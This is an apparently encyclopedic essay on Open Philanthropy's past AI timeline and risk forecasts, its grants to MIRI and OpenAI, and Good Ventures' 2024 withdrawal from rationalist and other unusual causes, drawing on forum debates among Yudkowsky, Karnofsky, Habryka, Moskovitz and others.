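Yudkowsky says the organization believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly any mental work a person can, was probably 30 or more years away, and that the chance of utter ruin from AI was 10% or less. His examples are Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on timelines and a 2021 report in which her colleague Joe Carlsmith put the risk at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalls that Open Philanthropy staff told him in person that these reports represented the organization's view, and that they advised his own institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to address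 those premises if it wanted funding.

### What would change Yudkowsky's mind

Yudkowsky asked insiders for evidence from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said he would change his mind if it showed either that people who expected AGI sooner or thought ruin more likely had held real power over substantial sums, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He ruled out evidence that the organization merely tolerated dissent, such as internal debates or forum posts by mid-level staff.

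He also refused to count public statements that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared them to an announcement by a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship. Someone is yelling for everyone to get to the lifeboats, and just as a few passengers may be starting to listen, the expert announces a 10% chance of the ship sinking within a week. The expert sounds concerned but makes people less likely to leave. The comparison holds only if the yelling would have worked had the expert kept quiet. If most passengers thought the ship could not sink, a respected expert's 10% estimate might have got more people moving. The comparison also leaves out what the expert did next, and a funder that takes a 10% chance seriously can spend a great deal in response.

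### How Cotra reached 2052

Cotra forecast transformative AI, which she defined as software that would speed up the world's economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. She first estimated how much computation training such a system would take with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she based her estimate on six comparisons, mostly with biology, which gave her report the nickname "Bio Anchors."

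| Comparison | Starting point | Operations needed with 2020 methods (median) | Operations needed after expected improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes while growing up | 10^28 | 10^26 |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network that learns from brief tasks | 10^31 | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^30 |
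| Medium-horizon network | A brain-sized network that needs longer tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 |
| Long-horizon network | A brain-sized network that needs very long tasks | 10^38 | 10^34 |
| Evolution | What all animal brains computed over the course of evolution | 10^41 | 10^36 |

Cotra then assumed that better methods would halve each requirement every two to three and a half years until it reached the lower figure, while chips got cheaper and companies spent more. Transformative AI would become affordable once a company's budget covered the requirement. She weighted the comparisons by how plausible she found them, which gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

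The forecast depends heavily on the weights because the comparisons in the table differ by a factor of 10 trillion. Suppose the computation a company can afford doubles every year and the requirement halves every two years. The gap shrinks by a factor of ten about every 2.2 years, so a requirement that is 10,000 times too high makes the forecast about nine years too late.

Yudkowsky attacked the method in a 2021 essay that called biology-inspired timelines a trick that never works. The roboticist Hans Moravec had tried something similar in 1988, estimating the brain's computing power and predicting that machines would match it by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that you can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. A steady halving of the requirement also can't account for a discovery that changes how people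 build AI. He summarized his reply in the 2025 discussion by saying that neither he nor Cotra knew the date, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on a direction for the error, her timelines were too long.

Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the forecast while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He valued it as a way to set limits on the plausible dates, even if it did not give the right one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, called it the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others that people had tried. Shah admitted that there was little evidence for its central assumption, a roughly constant gap between what nature and engineers achieve.

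Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, gave a better defense of the report by describing how he had used it. He recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought more likely and getting a median (the date by which the chance reaches 50%) of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same model could yield 2030 or 2050, people should admit that their intuition came first. Kokotajlo said that using the model had changed his intuitions. Even on his account, though, the model mostly shows which inputs matter, and a funder that adopted Cotra's median was adopting her judgment about those inputs.

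Whether 2052 was a bad forecast is still partly open. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who replied to Yudkowsky, pointed out that most economists consider even 6% annual world growth implausible this century, and Cotra's definition requires more than three times that. He still put his own median at about 2045. An AI that could defeat humanity might arrive well before one that makes the economy double in four years, so Yudkowsky conflates two different milestones when he describes the report as a forecast of AGI. Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT.

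### How Carlsmith reached 5%

Carlsmith asked whether power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the scenario into six steps, estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that plans and acts strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
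| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Yudkowsky calls this a blatant case of the "multiple stage fallacy," his name for making an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps. His standard example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six steps Donald Trump had to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. Forecasters tend to forget that someone who gets through the first three steps has shown strengths that make the rest easier. They also hesitate to give any step a probability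 near 100%, and overlook ways to reach the outcome that skip a step.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, and Carlsmith stated his estimates conditionally, so the objection is that he set them too low. If the first five estimates are each ten points too low and the last should be 100%, the risk is 12.7%, two and a half times his figure.

Timelines account for little of this disagreement. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%, according to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. Replacing Carlsmith's 65% with that figure raises his total only to 6.7%. The rest of the disagreement comes from his third, fourth and fifth steps, which concern how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people could stop it after something went wrong. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than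 10%, above the line Yudkowsky drew but far below near-certain ruin.

### Who believed what before ChatGPT

Yudkowsky's charge also covered the Oxford philosophers and researchers around effective altruism, and that part of it was weak. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a commenter asked who he meant, and Yudkowsky named William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the movement, as an example. MacAskill replied that he had been wrong about timelines, but that his colleague Toby Ord was a better example. In 2017 Ord's median timeline was 15 years, and he later put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10%.

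Ord then gave the results of an exercise he had run in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute. Each participant drew a curve showing how likely AGI was by each date, without seeing the others' curves. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of these was 2034, then 17 years away, and only two were 30 or more years away. The participants were well-known staff of the institute and recorded their forecasts at the time, so the results are stronger evidence than recollections. However, they show the views of Oxford researchers, who did not control Open Philanthropy's budget.

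Evidence about the people who did control it is mixed. Shah, who had some inside knowledge, agreed that a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin was a fair summary of the organization's views in 2020, though it left out a great deal. MacAskill had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, an AI safety group that Open Philanthropy funds, thought that most people working on its AI grants considered an AI takeover more likely than Carlsmith did.

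Karnofsky oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, so his views matter most. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he pointed to a post from November 2021 as a good record of what he had thought for several years. In that post he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2060, and two-thirds by 2100. Yudkowsky had remembered correctly that Karnofsky's median was later than Cotra's. Karnofsky now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031, and accepts that his old timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

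Karnofsky's record on ruin, however, contradicts Yudkowsky's account. In August 2022, before ChatGPT, Karnofsky was in charge of the AI grants and publicly rejected the "under 10%" belief, writing that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He later said he had held this view for most of the period in dispute. Yudkowsky answered that the statement was no help on a sinking ship, and suggested that "takeover" might include good outcomes. Another commenter, who thought the 90% ceiling was unhelpful, took Karnofsky to mean something catastrophic.

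### Whether forecasts steered the grants

Open Philanthropy could have been wrong about AI without its decisions suffering much. Karnofsky argued that a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action. He said that between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. In 2016 he wrote that he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10%, and that the cause would otherwise have had lower priority.

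Shlegeris thought most of the AI safety money was aimed at scenarios with earlier AI and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. Staff believed a funder could do more good in those scenarios, because a field with little time and few people gains more from help. Shah made the same point about technical research. The table assumes that AI arrives either early or late, and that a dollar does more good if AI arrives early. It shows the share of the dollar's expected value that comes from early arrival.

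| Chance of early arrival | Dollar does equal good either way | Dollar does 5 times as much good if AI is early | Dollar does 20 times as much good if AI is early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 36% | 69% |
| 30% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% | 95% |

If early scenarios are 20 times as easy to influence, a funder that gives them only a 10% chance will still focus mainly on them, and Shah and Shlegeris are right that the forecast hardly mattered. If they are five times as easy, the same funder will focus mostly on later dates, and raising its estimate from 10% to 50% would change many grants. Cotra agreed with a questioner that the difference between 2032 and 2050 was important and would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities. She added that colleagues were working on projects that might convince them of much shorter timelines. Her comments are hard to reconcile with the claim that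 forecasts made little difference.

One of these projects was a model by Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, which included how much AI would speed up AI research before it became transformative. Shah thought Cotra's dates were too late mainly because her forecast left this out. Davidson's report supported earlier dates, but it came out about two months after ChatGPT, which could make it seem that Open Philanthropy was only reacting to events. A commenter who had helped build the model said that the argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT. So Open Philanthropy had paid for work that undercut its best-known forecast before ChatGPT came out, although the public saw that work only afterwards.

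Another commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by people he considered senior advisers to Open Philanthropy on AI. They took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality because they feared others would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If he remembers correctly, some influential people held the views Yudkowsky favors while the public heard a calmer version. That would help defend Open Philanthropy's funding decisions but make it harder to defend what it promoted.

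Yudkowsky also thinks that money distorted the research. He argued that when a funder says AI is probably distant and won't kill everyone, but offers to pay for papers just in case, it gets papers that do more harm than good, because it selects people who fit and researchers know implicitly who pays them. Karnofsky knew about the general problem and repeated to 80,000 Hours a joke that once you become a philanthropist, you never tell a bad joke again, because everyone laughs. Shah remembered a staff member who wouldn't tell him what they believed about a question because grantees might adjust to it, which frustrated him at the time. But staff who keep their views private can't prevent a funder's published reports from influencing grantees in the same way.

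As a test case, Yudkowsky pointed to forecasts that Open Philanthropy had paid for from superforecasters, people with excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions. He suspected that they had sensed which answers the funder wanted. A commenter replied that the superforecasters had been far more skeptical of AI than Open Philanthropy was. In 2022 they expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra had predicted runs of $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters who wanted to please the funder would have come closer to her figure. Yudkowsky accepted that he should think it somewhat more likely that the forecasts were honest but poor.

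He also cited a contest that Open Philanthropy ran for essays challenging its views on AI. By his account, every prize went to an essay arguing for longer timelines or lower risk, and he said he could have predicted this. If he is right about the prizes, they are some evidence of what the judges found persuasive, but they don't show that the winning essays influenced grants.

Karnofsky had explained in 2016 that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave great weight to the judgment of individual leaders and program officers. Their personal forecasts could therefore matter more than they would at an institution that decides by vote, and a view could prevail without Open Philanthropy officially adopting it.

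### The grants to MIRI

Yudkowsky's clearest claim about money is that MIRI's chances of funding depended on the beliefs in the two reports. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI four general support grants totaling about $14.6 million.

| Year | Amount | Basis that Open Philanthropy gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Strong reservations about the research, but some chance of great value |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | A very favorable expert review of one piece of research |
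| 2019 | About $2.7 million over two years | Advice of a committee on effective altruist groups |
| 2020 | About $7.7 million over two years, including about $1.5 million from another donor | Advice of the same committee |

The dates don't fit a simple version of Yudkowsky's claim. Open Philanthropy made the largest grant in early 2020, before Cotra had circulated her report and a year before Carlsmith published his. People may have held the views before they wrote them down, and Yudkowsky may be right about the advice he got in person. But the reports can't explain the small 2016 grant.

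Open Philanthropy's stated reasons also differ from the ones he gives. In 2016 it asked outside experts and its own technical advisers to review MIRI's papers, which used mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner should behave. The reviewers were mostly unimpressed. A year later, an expert gave a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Open Philanthropy remained skeptical but now thought the research had a better chance of being extremely valuable. Someone who expected AGI in ten years could have made the same judgments about MIRI's research, and might even have been harsher, because its theory would take a long time to produce useful results.

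Open Philanthropy chose the size of its first grant to MIRI partly to signal how far it endorsed the organization. A commenter recalled that it could have given up to $1.5 million and settled on $500,000. He had also heard that academics thought MIRI's staff were cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its credibility, though he called this a rumor. Concern for its reputation would explain a smaller grant even if Open Philanthropy held no false beliefs about AI.

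### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab little more than a year old. This was sixty times MIRI's first grant and twice the total MIRI got from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy wrote that the main reason for the grant was the partnership, not the value of the money to OpenAI, whose backers had already pledged $1 billion. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, where he could press for attention to safety and good governance.

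A funder that thinks a few laboratories will build powerful AI has good reason to want a board seat at one of them while seats are cheap. One defender of the grant suggested that Open Philanthropy lacked the knowledge to do safety research itself and gave the money to an organization better placed to do it. Some influence lasted after the money ran out. Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was among the directors who dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023.

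Altman returned within days and Toner left the board, so the influence failed when it was most needed. Critics add that the grant lent a safety funder's approval to a company that went on to speed up the race to build AI. One commenter later objected that the published reasoning for the grant seemed to take seriously the idea that making AGI open source is compatible with safety. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Readers can discount Open Philanthropy's judgment because of these ties, but disclosing them didn't make that judgment independent.

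The grant may have been Open Philanthropy's most consequential mistake about AI, but it is weak evidence that the organization held long timelines. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 would have had less reason to pay $30 million for influence over a young laboratory in 2017. A commenter in the 2025 discussion made a similar point, that the grant could have followed from long timelines, short ones, or Altman's persuasiveness. Yudkowsky's account needs evidence about the reasoning behind the grant, and he offers none.

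### Yudkowsky's own record

Yudkowsky's forecasting record is relevant to whether Open Philanthropy should have listened to him. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, reviewed that record in a 2022 post and saw a pattern of dramatic and overconfident predictions. As a young man, Yudkowsky had believed that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers, or of a typical member of Open Philanthropy's own research team.

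Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked, and after the discussion he admitted that he should have either defended his main conclusion better or dropped it. A critic replied that people who break new ground have mixed records because they make large claims, and that effective altruists had moved much closer to Yudkowsky's position over the previous decade. Both can be right, since a funder could have taken Yudkowsky's arguments much more seriously as a source of ideas while treating his probabilities with caution.

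Yudkowsky's statements about dates were few and partly joking. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, he wrote that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. A commenter read these as a median of 2028 to 2030 and guessed that Cotra's equivalent, for AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone, would have been about 2056. The commenter judged that Yudkowsky would prove closer if such AI arrived before 2037, which he thought 55% likely. Yudkowsky said he had told Cotra that nobody knew the date, and that saying so was better than saying many wrong things. But a funder choosing between grants can't use that answer to decide how much to spend on the next five years.

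### What the funder's leaders said in 2026

In his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger wrote that he was struck by how much better people with short AGI timelines had predicted progress than he had. Each year he had told himself that progress might continue, while on some level expecting it to slow, and it hadn't slowed. He now saw continued fast progress as the default. In a footnote he added that investors also create bubbles by extending trends in this way.

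Later that year, the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants went further, writing in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that people who had taken short timelines seriously "are looking increasingly correct." The post cites rapid gains in capability, the rise of AI that writes software with little help, and the revenue of AI companies. The writer remains uncertain about the timing and thinks most of the organization's AI work is worth doing even if transformative AI is far off.

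These admissions about timelines are important, but Berger was running the global health work when Cotra and Carlsmith wrote, so his old forecasts did not guide the AI grants. Karnofsky's forecasts did, so his concession in Yudkowsky's discussion is more damaging. But he denies that acting on the advice of people with shorter timelines would have been better. He recalls that many of them wanted more money for technical research and less for policy, and that some treated the amount paid out as a goal in itself. He would reject that approach even if AGI were a year away.

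None of the admissions concerns the chance of ruin, and AI arriving early doesn't settle whether people can control it. Shah said he still thought 10% was a reasonable estimate because researchers had not gathered much evidence either way. Yudkowsky thinks a figure that low shows a failure to understand the problem.

In 2025 Claire Zabel, a longtime staff member, started a team to work out what Coefficient Giving should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams continued to plan for a range of arrival dates. Karnofsky says he had been asking the same question since 2016, as one of many he considered while in charge.

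## The 2024 withdrawal from rationalist projects

Open Philanthropy's AI grants also depended on what Tuna and Moskovitz were willing to answer for in public. In June 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several small areas, including some that rationalists valued highly. In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community.

### What Good Ventures announced

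Good Ventures wrote that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, would not enter new causes in the near term. No whole program closed, and the exits made up less than 10% of any one focus area and less than 5% of the foundation's yearly grants. If it was giving about $600 million a year, a figure one critic took from its website, the exits came to under $30 million. While expanding quickly, the foundation had underestimated how much time each new area would take, and it now wanted strategies that its leaders felt "more bought in" on. It added that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that it was very likely passing up significant chances to do good.

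The announcement did not name the areas. Berger (2024), in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum on June 14 and gave one example. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore research on whether AI systems, or "digital minds", could have interests that matter morally, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. A commenter who knew the animal field added wild animal welfare, all work on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. The farm animal budget stayed the same, so money that had gone to shrimp could go to hens or pigs. In November, Tremlett (2024), in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, pointed out that neither organization had published a list and asked the affected groups to come forward.

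Berger apologized to grantees for the surprise. He called the field's heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes. Because staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that might take up the donors' limited time, he expected the opportunities left for other donors to look better. He invited anyone interested in funding work on digital minds to get in touch, and said Open Philanthropy would start advising more outside donors sooner than it had planned.

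### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, was the most persistent critic in the discussion under *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*. He thought "limited capacity" was a euphemism. In his view, the donors did not value some of this work, Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them, and the donors disliked projects that could harm their reputation or were generally "weird."

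Habryka's best evidence was Lightcone. Good Ventures said it was cutting the number of areas its leaders had to follow, but Lightcone had become ineligible for grants even though it worked on AI safety, which remained one of Good Ventures' priorities. Habryka concluded that the policy was closer to a blacklist of particular methods, associations and conclusions than to a shorter list of causes.

Habryka thought this would damage AI work because of how the field had grown. Its early contributors were willing to follow arguments to conclusions that others found ridiculous. They gathered around places such as LessWrong, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and also worked on wild animal suffering, decision theory (how a rational agent should choose) and whether a computer could run a copy of a human mind. He credited this work with attracting other wealthy donors to AI risk, including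 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He argued that if funders avoid such questions, the most capable and principled people will lose interest in the field.

Moskovitz found it hard to believe that those donors would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy's grants, and neither man could test the claim. Habryka's argument is stronger for digital minds, a topic that bears directly on AI safety. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested in the thread that people might offer an AI system something it wants in return for revealing that its goals differ from theirs. To do so, they would need to know whether it has preferences and what they are. Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that the plan would work because the AI would suspect a trick, but he agreed that the moral status of AI could soon become a very large issue.

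Habryka expanded on the point about reputation in a podcast the following year. According to the summary in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), he dates the change to between mid-2023 and early 2024, when Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation. After that, he says, a project had to be good and carry little reputational risk, and the low risk had to be obvious because staff communicated too little with the donors to settle doubtful cases.

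If Habryka is right, the 5% figure understates the effect. Suppose staff find 100 good projects, 30 of which look unusual, and the donors would object to only 5 of those. Staff who can't ask which 5 will be tempted to drop all 30, including the 25 that the donors would have accepted. Moskovitz partly conceded this, writing that his decisions had evidently had an unintended chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's staff and that he would try to reduce it. His concession supports Habryka's explanation but doesn't show how many projects staff dropped.

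Habryka's account is not neutral, since he had lost funding himself and told Moskovitz that he thought the foundation's whole portfolio was quite bad for the world. He also overstated some details. In a comment that Tremlett's readers discussed, which he labeled speculation, he listed organizations and researchers who he believed could no longer get Open Philanthropy money, including the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group. Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, later wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and would do so again, depending on its needs.

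### Moskovitz's replies

Replying to critics in the thread, Moskovitz first said that Habryka's guess about reputation and weirdness was basically right, though he thought the harm fell on the whole effective altruism movement as well as on him and Tuna. He later withdrew this because readers took him to mean bad publicity alone. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were also at stake, and that all of them were "more finite than capital." He said that while the foundation was expanding, its money had felt almost unlimited, and he and his colleagues had wrongly assumed the same about everything else.

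He gave two examples. The couple's political work in the United States made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it enough to bear the anxiety. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time but wasn't convinced that it deserved attention he could give to chickens, cows and pigs. The grants were small, but the number of such areas kept growing. He said the cuts were in areas where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble was high, and that AI safety deserved more of his limited attention.

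If following an area takes a fixed amount of donors' attention, it can make sense to drop a very good small grant. Suppose that following any area takes time the donors value at $1 million. A $500,000 program that does twice as much good per dollar as the alternatives gains the equivalent of only $500,000, so it isn't worth their time. A $50 million program that is just 10% better gains the equivalent of $5 million, so it is. A donor who already cares about the small program and doesn't mind the time should fund it. Moskovitz hoped that someone who felt strongly about insects would take over that area.

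This reasoning fits insects better than Lightcone, which was an existing grantee in a field the donors were keeping. One commenter asked why research on digital minds should take more of the donors' attention than technical AI safety, and said the explanation made no sense without more detail. Habryka urged Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy judge whether Lightcone's work reduced AI risk. Moskovitz replied that he had disagreed with the results of grants too often to trust anyone by default, and that he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough either. He had first tried to remove only the troublesome grants, but couldn't tell in advance which ones they would be.

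Moskovitz also thought he would be blamed for a grant no matter who chose it. He had once proposed funding an independent organization that would make unusual grants, but his team persuaded him that critics would ignore the distinction. Many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz said he hadn't voted for Boudin and that the only link was a 2019 grant to a group that backed Boudin years later for unrelated reasons. A public correction had helped only a little.

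Moskovitz objected to a habit rationalists call decoupling, which means judging an idea separately from the person who holds it and from its associations. He thought it had become a purity test that brought in people with fringe opinions so long as they were right about one unpopular thing. He didn't want to discover again that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed. He wrote that if rationalists wanted a free hand, they should find funders who sincerely shared their outlook. Habryka answered that he had never asked for a free hand, only for Moskovitz to judge him by his effect on AI risk. He added that rationalists are very selective about whom they come to respect, even when they listen to almost anyone.

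Moskovitz then wrote that he was done answering for the rationalist community, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). This is the clearest explanation he gave for withdrawing from rationalist projects. He was no longer deciding by expected value, so no estimate of Lightcone's effect on AI risk could have changed his mind.

### Whether the work was a reputational risk

Moskovitz worried that research on digital minds encouraged people to believe that AI safety is about machines becoming conscious and turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films, although AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. If he was right, a small grant for digital minds research could make a much larger AI safety program less effective, and even a donor concerned only with expected value should take this into account.

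The thread contained little evidence, and nobody offered a survey or other measure of how a grant for digital minds affects the public's view of AI safety. One commenter observed that most of the previous year's bad press about effective altruism had concerned AI risk, FTX and billionaire philanthropy, and that little of it had concerned the areas Good Ventures was leaving. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of negative attention would continue, and said he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations. Another commenter reported that even highly educated friends found it strange to spend money on the welfare of future AI.

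A funder that avoids unusual work is also unlikely to notice the opportunities it misses. A commenter on animal welfare argued that some of the most cost-effective projects, such as stunning shrimp before slaughter to reduce their pain, could raise money only because effective altruists were willing to explore strange ideas. Other groups were already campaigning for hens before effective altruists arrived. Since Open Philanthropy looks for neglected causes, it should expect some of its best opportunities to seem odd to most people.

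### Conservatives and AI policy

Habryka's most contested claim was that Open Philanthropy would not fund any policy work even slightly right of center. He attributed this to Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party and thought it pushed AI safety toward one side of American politics. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied, "This is false," but gave no evidence. Someone else cited Open Philanthropy's support for a Norwegian think tank that worked with conservative lawmakers, but Habryka's claim was about the United States.

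Habryka gave an AI model a spreadsheet of 151 grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2024 and asked it to pick out any to right-of-center American policy groups. It found none. When another commenter suggested asking the same about left-of-center work, the model listed 11. These included grants for housing reform, plant-based food groups and the Clinton Health Access Initiative's work on foreign aid, all of which also have conservative supporters. The result is weak evidence of bias because the labels were loose.

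Better evidence came from Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy. On November 14, 2024, he posted corrections to what he called misconceptions among rationalists and effective altruists (lukeprog 2024, *lukeprog's Quick takes*). He said that AI policy work aimed at conservatives was especially urgent and neglected, and that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended it to several funders. A reader noticed that he hadn't named Good Ventures among the funders. Five days later, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He called the boundaries fuzzy and said they were far from the ban Habryka had described. Good Ventures still funded programs whose members regularly worked with Republicans.

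Habryka had therefore exaggerated a real restriction. He and Muehlhauser also disagreed about its effect. Muehlhauser said other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for conservative AI policy work, but good projects were lacking. Habryka thought there were capable people Muehlhauser couldn't see because the funders' earlier choices had kept them away. They could both be right, since people rarely start organizations they expect the largest funder to turn down.

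Muehlhauser spent much of his note arguing that outsiders can infer little from a refusal. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turns down most proposals, for many reasons, and that most of the guesses he had heard about particular cases were wrong. It often declined good projects because another funder suited them better. It had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on basic points, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. Several of its grantees regularly criticized the leading AI companies, and he thought such criticism was still too rare. These points count against the idea that only agreeable people got money, but they don't address Habryka's narrower complaint about work that might embarrass the donors.

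### Who paid instead

Muehlhauser wrote that his organization advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures on catastrophic risks. In the past year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had just stopped funding. He considered Good Ventures among the most open and flexible of the AI funders he advised. The others were independent and turned down most of his recommendations.

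Habryka estimated that Good Ventures still accounted for about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, but Muehlhauser disputed this. Open Philanthropy later reported over $100 million from other donors in 2024. With Habryka's figure of $600 million a year from Good Ventures, Good Ventures' share would be about 86%. Habryka wanted to leave out money that would have gone to the same places without Open Philanthropy's advice, and his 95% would be right if Open Philanthropy had caused no more than about $32 million of the other giving. Much of the outside money was for causes such as lead poisoning, so the total doesn't show how well it replaced the lost grants.

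| Work that Good Ventures left or declined | Who paid afterwards | Good Ventures' position since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative, a research group | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 | No announced change |
| Insect welfare research at Rethink Priorities | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 | No announced change |
| Other invertebrate and wild animal research at Rethink Priorities | No secure funder when it appealed for support | No announced change |
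| Digital minds | Some donors, with no long-term commitments at Rethink Priorities | Open to grants |
| Some right-of-center AI policy work | Other donors whom Open Philanthropy advised | Considers more of it, case by case |

The Rethink Priorities entries come from a reply to Tremlett's question about lost funding. The research group had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its work over the previous 18 months. The reply described its estimate of the group's lost funding for digital minds work as speculative.

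Rationalist projects could turn to Tallinn, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He was already a large donor before 2024, so his money makes up for the exits only where they led him to give more. Habryka had worked on that fund and had built Lightspeed Grants so that other wealthy people could give in the same way. By his account, Open Philanthropy had refused to pay for Lightspeed's development about a year before the exits, and its staff had discouraged him from working on either project. Another commenter thought it reasonable to leave these costs to Tallinn. Habryka agreed that the refusal wasn't crazy, but he blamed Open Philanthropy for much of the field's dependence on a single donor. Moskovitz regretted any discouragement and said he also wanted more funders.

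In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) described 2024 as the start of a major shift toward working with more donors. On October 1, 2025, he announced that Good Ventures was again open to supporting work on digital minds, and would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on the largest strategic questions facing civilization. Berger didn't think this was a huge change, since Open Philanthropy could increasingly find other donors for such work. He did not mention insects, wild animals or rationalist organizations such as Lightcone.

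### What the exits meant for diversification

Good Ventures kept funding global health, farm animals and catastrophic risks, and the exits cut less than a tenth of any focus area. Its money was still divided among the main worldviews, so by that measure diversification survived. The exits conflict more with Karnofsky's 2018 principle that a donor should fund the very best opportunities under every plausible worldview. Someone who gives even a little weight to insects may rank work on them very highly because there are so many, and Good Ventures stopped funding that work. The exits also gave up some of the option value that Karnofsky had praised. Good Ventures returned to digital minds after about 15 months, and the field could have had more trained researchers by then if the funding had continued.

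Moskovitz's reason for leaving the rationalists had little to do with worldviews. A donor could refuse to fund Lightcone because he didn't want to answer for its guests, however many worldviews he held. The 2016 essay assumed a funder that would support causes it doubted if reasonable people found them plausible. By 2024 Moskovitz wanted to believe in each cause himself, or at least feel able to defend it.

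Both decisions involved reputation. The essay had listed public understanding as a benefit of working in many causes, on the view that popular causes help the public accept the stranger ones. In Moskovitz's experience, the stranger causes made all of his work harder to defend. A donor can hold both beliefs, and will then prefer a broad set of causes that most people already respect. Such a donor could fund causes from several worldviews and a growing amount of AI safety work while still excluding many of the people who first argued that AI was dangerous.

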